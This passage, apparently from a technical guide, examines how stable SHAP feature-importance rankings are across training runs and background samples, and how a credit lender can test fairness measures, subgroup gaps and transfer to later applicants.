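Changing only the seed can make feature rankings look more stable than they are. Caraker and colleagues found that XGBoost produced identical rankings for every seed when each tree used all the rows and features. When they fixed the seed and used a different 80% of the rows in each run, 45 of 435 feature pairs in a breast cancer data set changed order in more than 10% of comparisons. XGBoost uses all rows and features by default, so the paper's short sample code, which changes only the seed, would train 25 identical models.

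On the German Credit dataset, Caraker and colleagues found that the applicant's job and whether the applicant had a telephone swapped places in the importance ranking in 40% of comparisons. Averaging the importance scores from 25 models removed the swaps. In the Lending Club loan data, none of the correlated pairs was unstable, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important.

The paper suggests training five models to check whether two features are tied. The analyst divides the average difference between their scores by its standard error, and treats the features as tied if the result is below 1.96. With only five models, the usual threshold for such a test is 2.78. A result above the threshold also shows only which feature ranks higher on average. By the paper's formula, a pair with a result of exactly 1.96 would still rank in the opposite order in about 19% of single runs,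 so the lender should select features by their averaged scores.

#### The whole ranking and the top of it

A ranking can look stable overall while the features at the top keep changing. Balfaqih and Arief measured the stability of both the full ranking and the top five over 20 training runs on their 47 features. The overlap below is the number of features that two top-five lists share, divided by the number that appear in either list.

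| Model | Rank correlation, all features | Overlap of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting and random forest | 0.76 to 0.79 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| Least stable neural network | – | 0.38 |
| Different model types, averaged over runs | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.44 |

An overlap of 0.44 means that two lists share about three of their five features. The model types relied on partly different features even though their accuracies were within four percentage points. Logistic regression had the most stable complete ranking (0.917), while the tree-based models had the most stable top fives. The tree-based models gave many features scores near zero. The order of those features changed easily, but this would rarely affect which features a lender keeps.

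High correlations in other studies need the same caution. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 between rankings from different parts of the data, but only 0.57 to 0.66 within a group of 7 to 12 similar features. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) reports a larger change in rankings in heart study data, where two measures of blood pressure ranked first and second in one model and near the bottom in others.

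#### Background data

How much the background sample matters depends on the data and the model. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the training seed and the background sample separately. The training seed usually mattered more on small data sets such as German Credit, while the background sample mattered more on two data sets with about 45,000 cases each. In Caraker and colleagues' test on the small breast cancer data set, retraining a neural network made 87% of feature pairs unstable. Drawing new background samples made 11% unstable with 50 cases per sample and 4% with 200.

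Hwang and colleagues used samples of 100 background cases and found that, for one type of neural network, the top three features for the same applicant often differed between runs. The differences exceeded a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings in 28% of comparisons on German Credit and 49% on a larger credit data set. These rankings explained single predictions, but averaging over many applicants should make a ranking for feature selection more stable.

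Stability alone can also be misleading. Replacing the background sample with a few cluster averages made the explanations more consistent between runs. But for a decision tree on the larger credit data set, 89% of these explanations differed from those based on the full training data by more than the benchmark, compared with only 6% when random samples were used.

#### Differences between groups

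SHAP scores may be less reliable for some groups than for others, but the evidence is mixed. Popoola and Sheppard measured how much a combination of SHAP and LIME explanations changed when they slightly altered a person's data. In recidivism data, the explanations for an ordinary neural network had a stability score of 0.73 for one subgroup defined by race and gender, and 0.85 to 0.88 for the other three, where 1 means no change. The least stable subgroup was also the smallest, so some of the difference may be noise.

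*GESD*, a related paper by Popoola and Sheppard, tested SHAP and LIME separately on recidivism data. The difference between two groups was not statistically significant with SHAP for either logistic regression (p = 0.96) or a neural network (p = 0.25), but it was significant with LIME for both (p = 0.01 and 0.008). The test used only 100 cases, so it could have missed a modest difference with SHAP. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier healthcare study in which both methods were less stable for minority patients, who are often underrepresented in training data.

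None of these studies tested whether feature selection was less stable for some groups. But a score that compares average SHAP values between groups is limited by the precision of the smaller group's average. If 50 of 1,000 applicants belong to the disadvantaged group and SHAP values vary equally in both groups, the standard error of the disadvantaged group's average is more than four times that of the other group's average. The lender should resample each group separately and check whether a feature's contribution to the gap keeps the same sign.

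### Other measures, subgroups and later applicants

The lender should write down its main fairness measure before seeing any results, then report several others. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) describes how someone can hide unfairness by choosing a favourable measure, or by adding or leaving out protected attributes. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) found that changing only how they evaluated a model could make its fairness score vary widely.

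Checking a second fairness measure can reveal that a model has improved one kind of fairness while worsening another. In Popoola and Sheppard's tests on recidivism data, one fairness constraint cut the parity gap from 0.260 to 0.073, but the equalized odds gap rose from 0.042 to 0.350 and the AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.899.

Equalized odds is harder to check in lending because a new model may approve people the old one refused, and nobody knows how many of them would have repaid. Any estimate of the equalized odds gap for all applicants therefore depends on assumptions about those people.

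Testing other thresholds reveals a gap that closes only at the chosen one. The lender should check every threshold it might adopt, since a change in funding costs or the economy could lead it to approve more or fewer people.

Subgroup tests can show that a model is fair to women and to Black applicants overall but not to Black women. But sampling error makes the largest estimated gap among several subgroups greater than zero even for a perfectly fair model. If four subgroups have the same true approval rate and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the largest gap between any two will average about 0.10. With eight subgroups, it will average about 0.14. The lender should compare the largest gap with these figures before concluding that the model is unfair.

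A final test on later applicants, or on applicants from another region, reveals features that worked only in the original data. Stable SHAP rankings do not guarantee that features will work on new data. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.99 between a random forest's SHAP rankings across training runs on elite matches, but limited transfer to university football. A credit lender has to wait to see whether later applicants repay, but it can compare their approval rates and predicted risks immediately.

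### Symptoms and next steps

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The gap stays the same after retraining | Other features carry the same information | Replace the whole group of related features, or train with a constraint |
| Random removal works just as well | The ranking adds nothing | Check the signs of the scores and which outcome they measure |
| The improvement shrinks in the final test | The lender chose the luckiest of many candidates | Report the final figure, and get new test data before choosing again |
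| The selected features change between runs | Features overlap, or there are too few cases | Average the scores of several models, and treat close features as tied |
| Parity improves but equalized odds gets worse | The two measures conflict | Decide which matters more, and set a limit for the other |
| One small subgroup has a large gap | Chance, or a real harm that the average hides | Collect more cases and measure the gap again |
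| Performance drops for later applicants | A feature relied on a temporary pattern | Compare loss-based scores between periods, then retrain |
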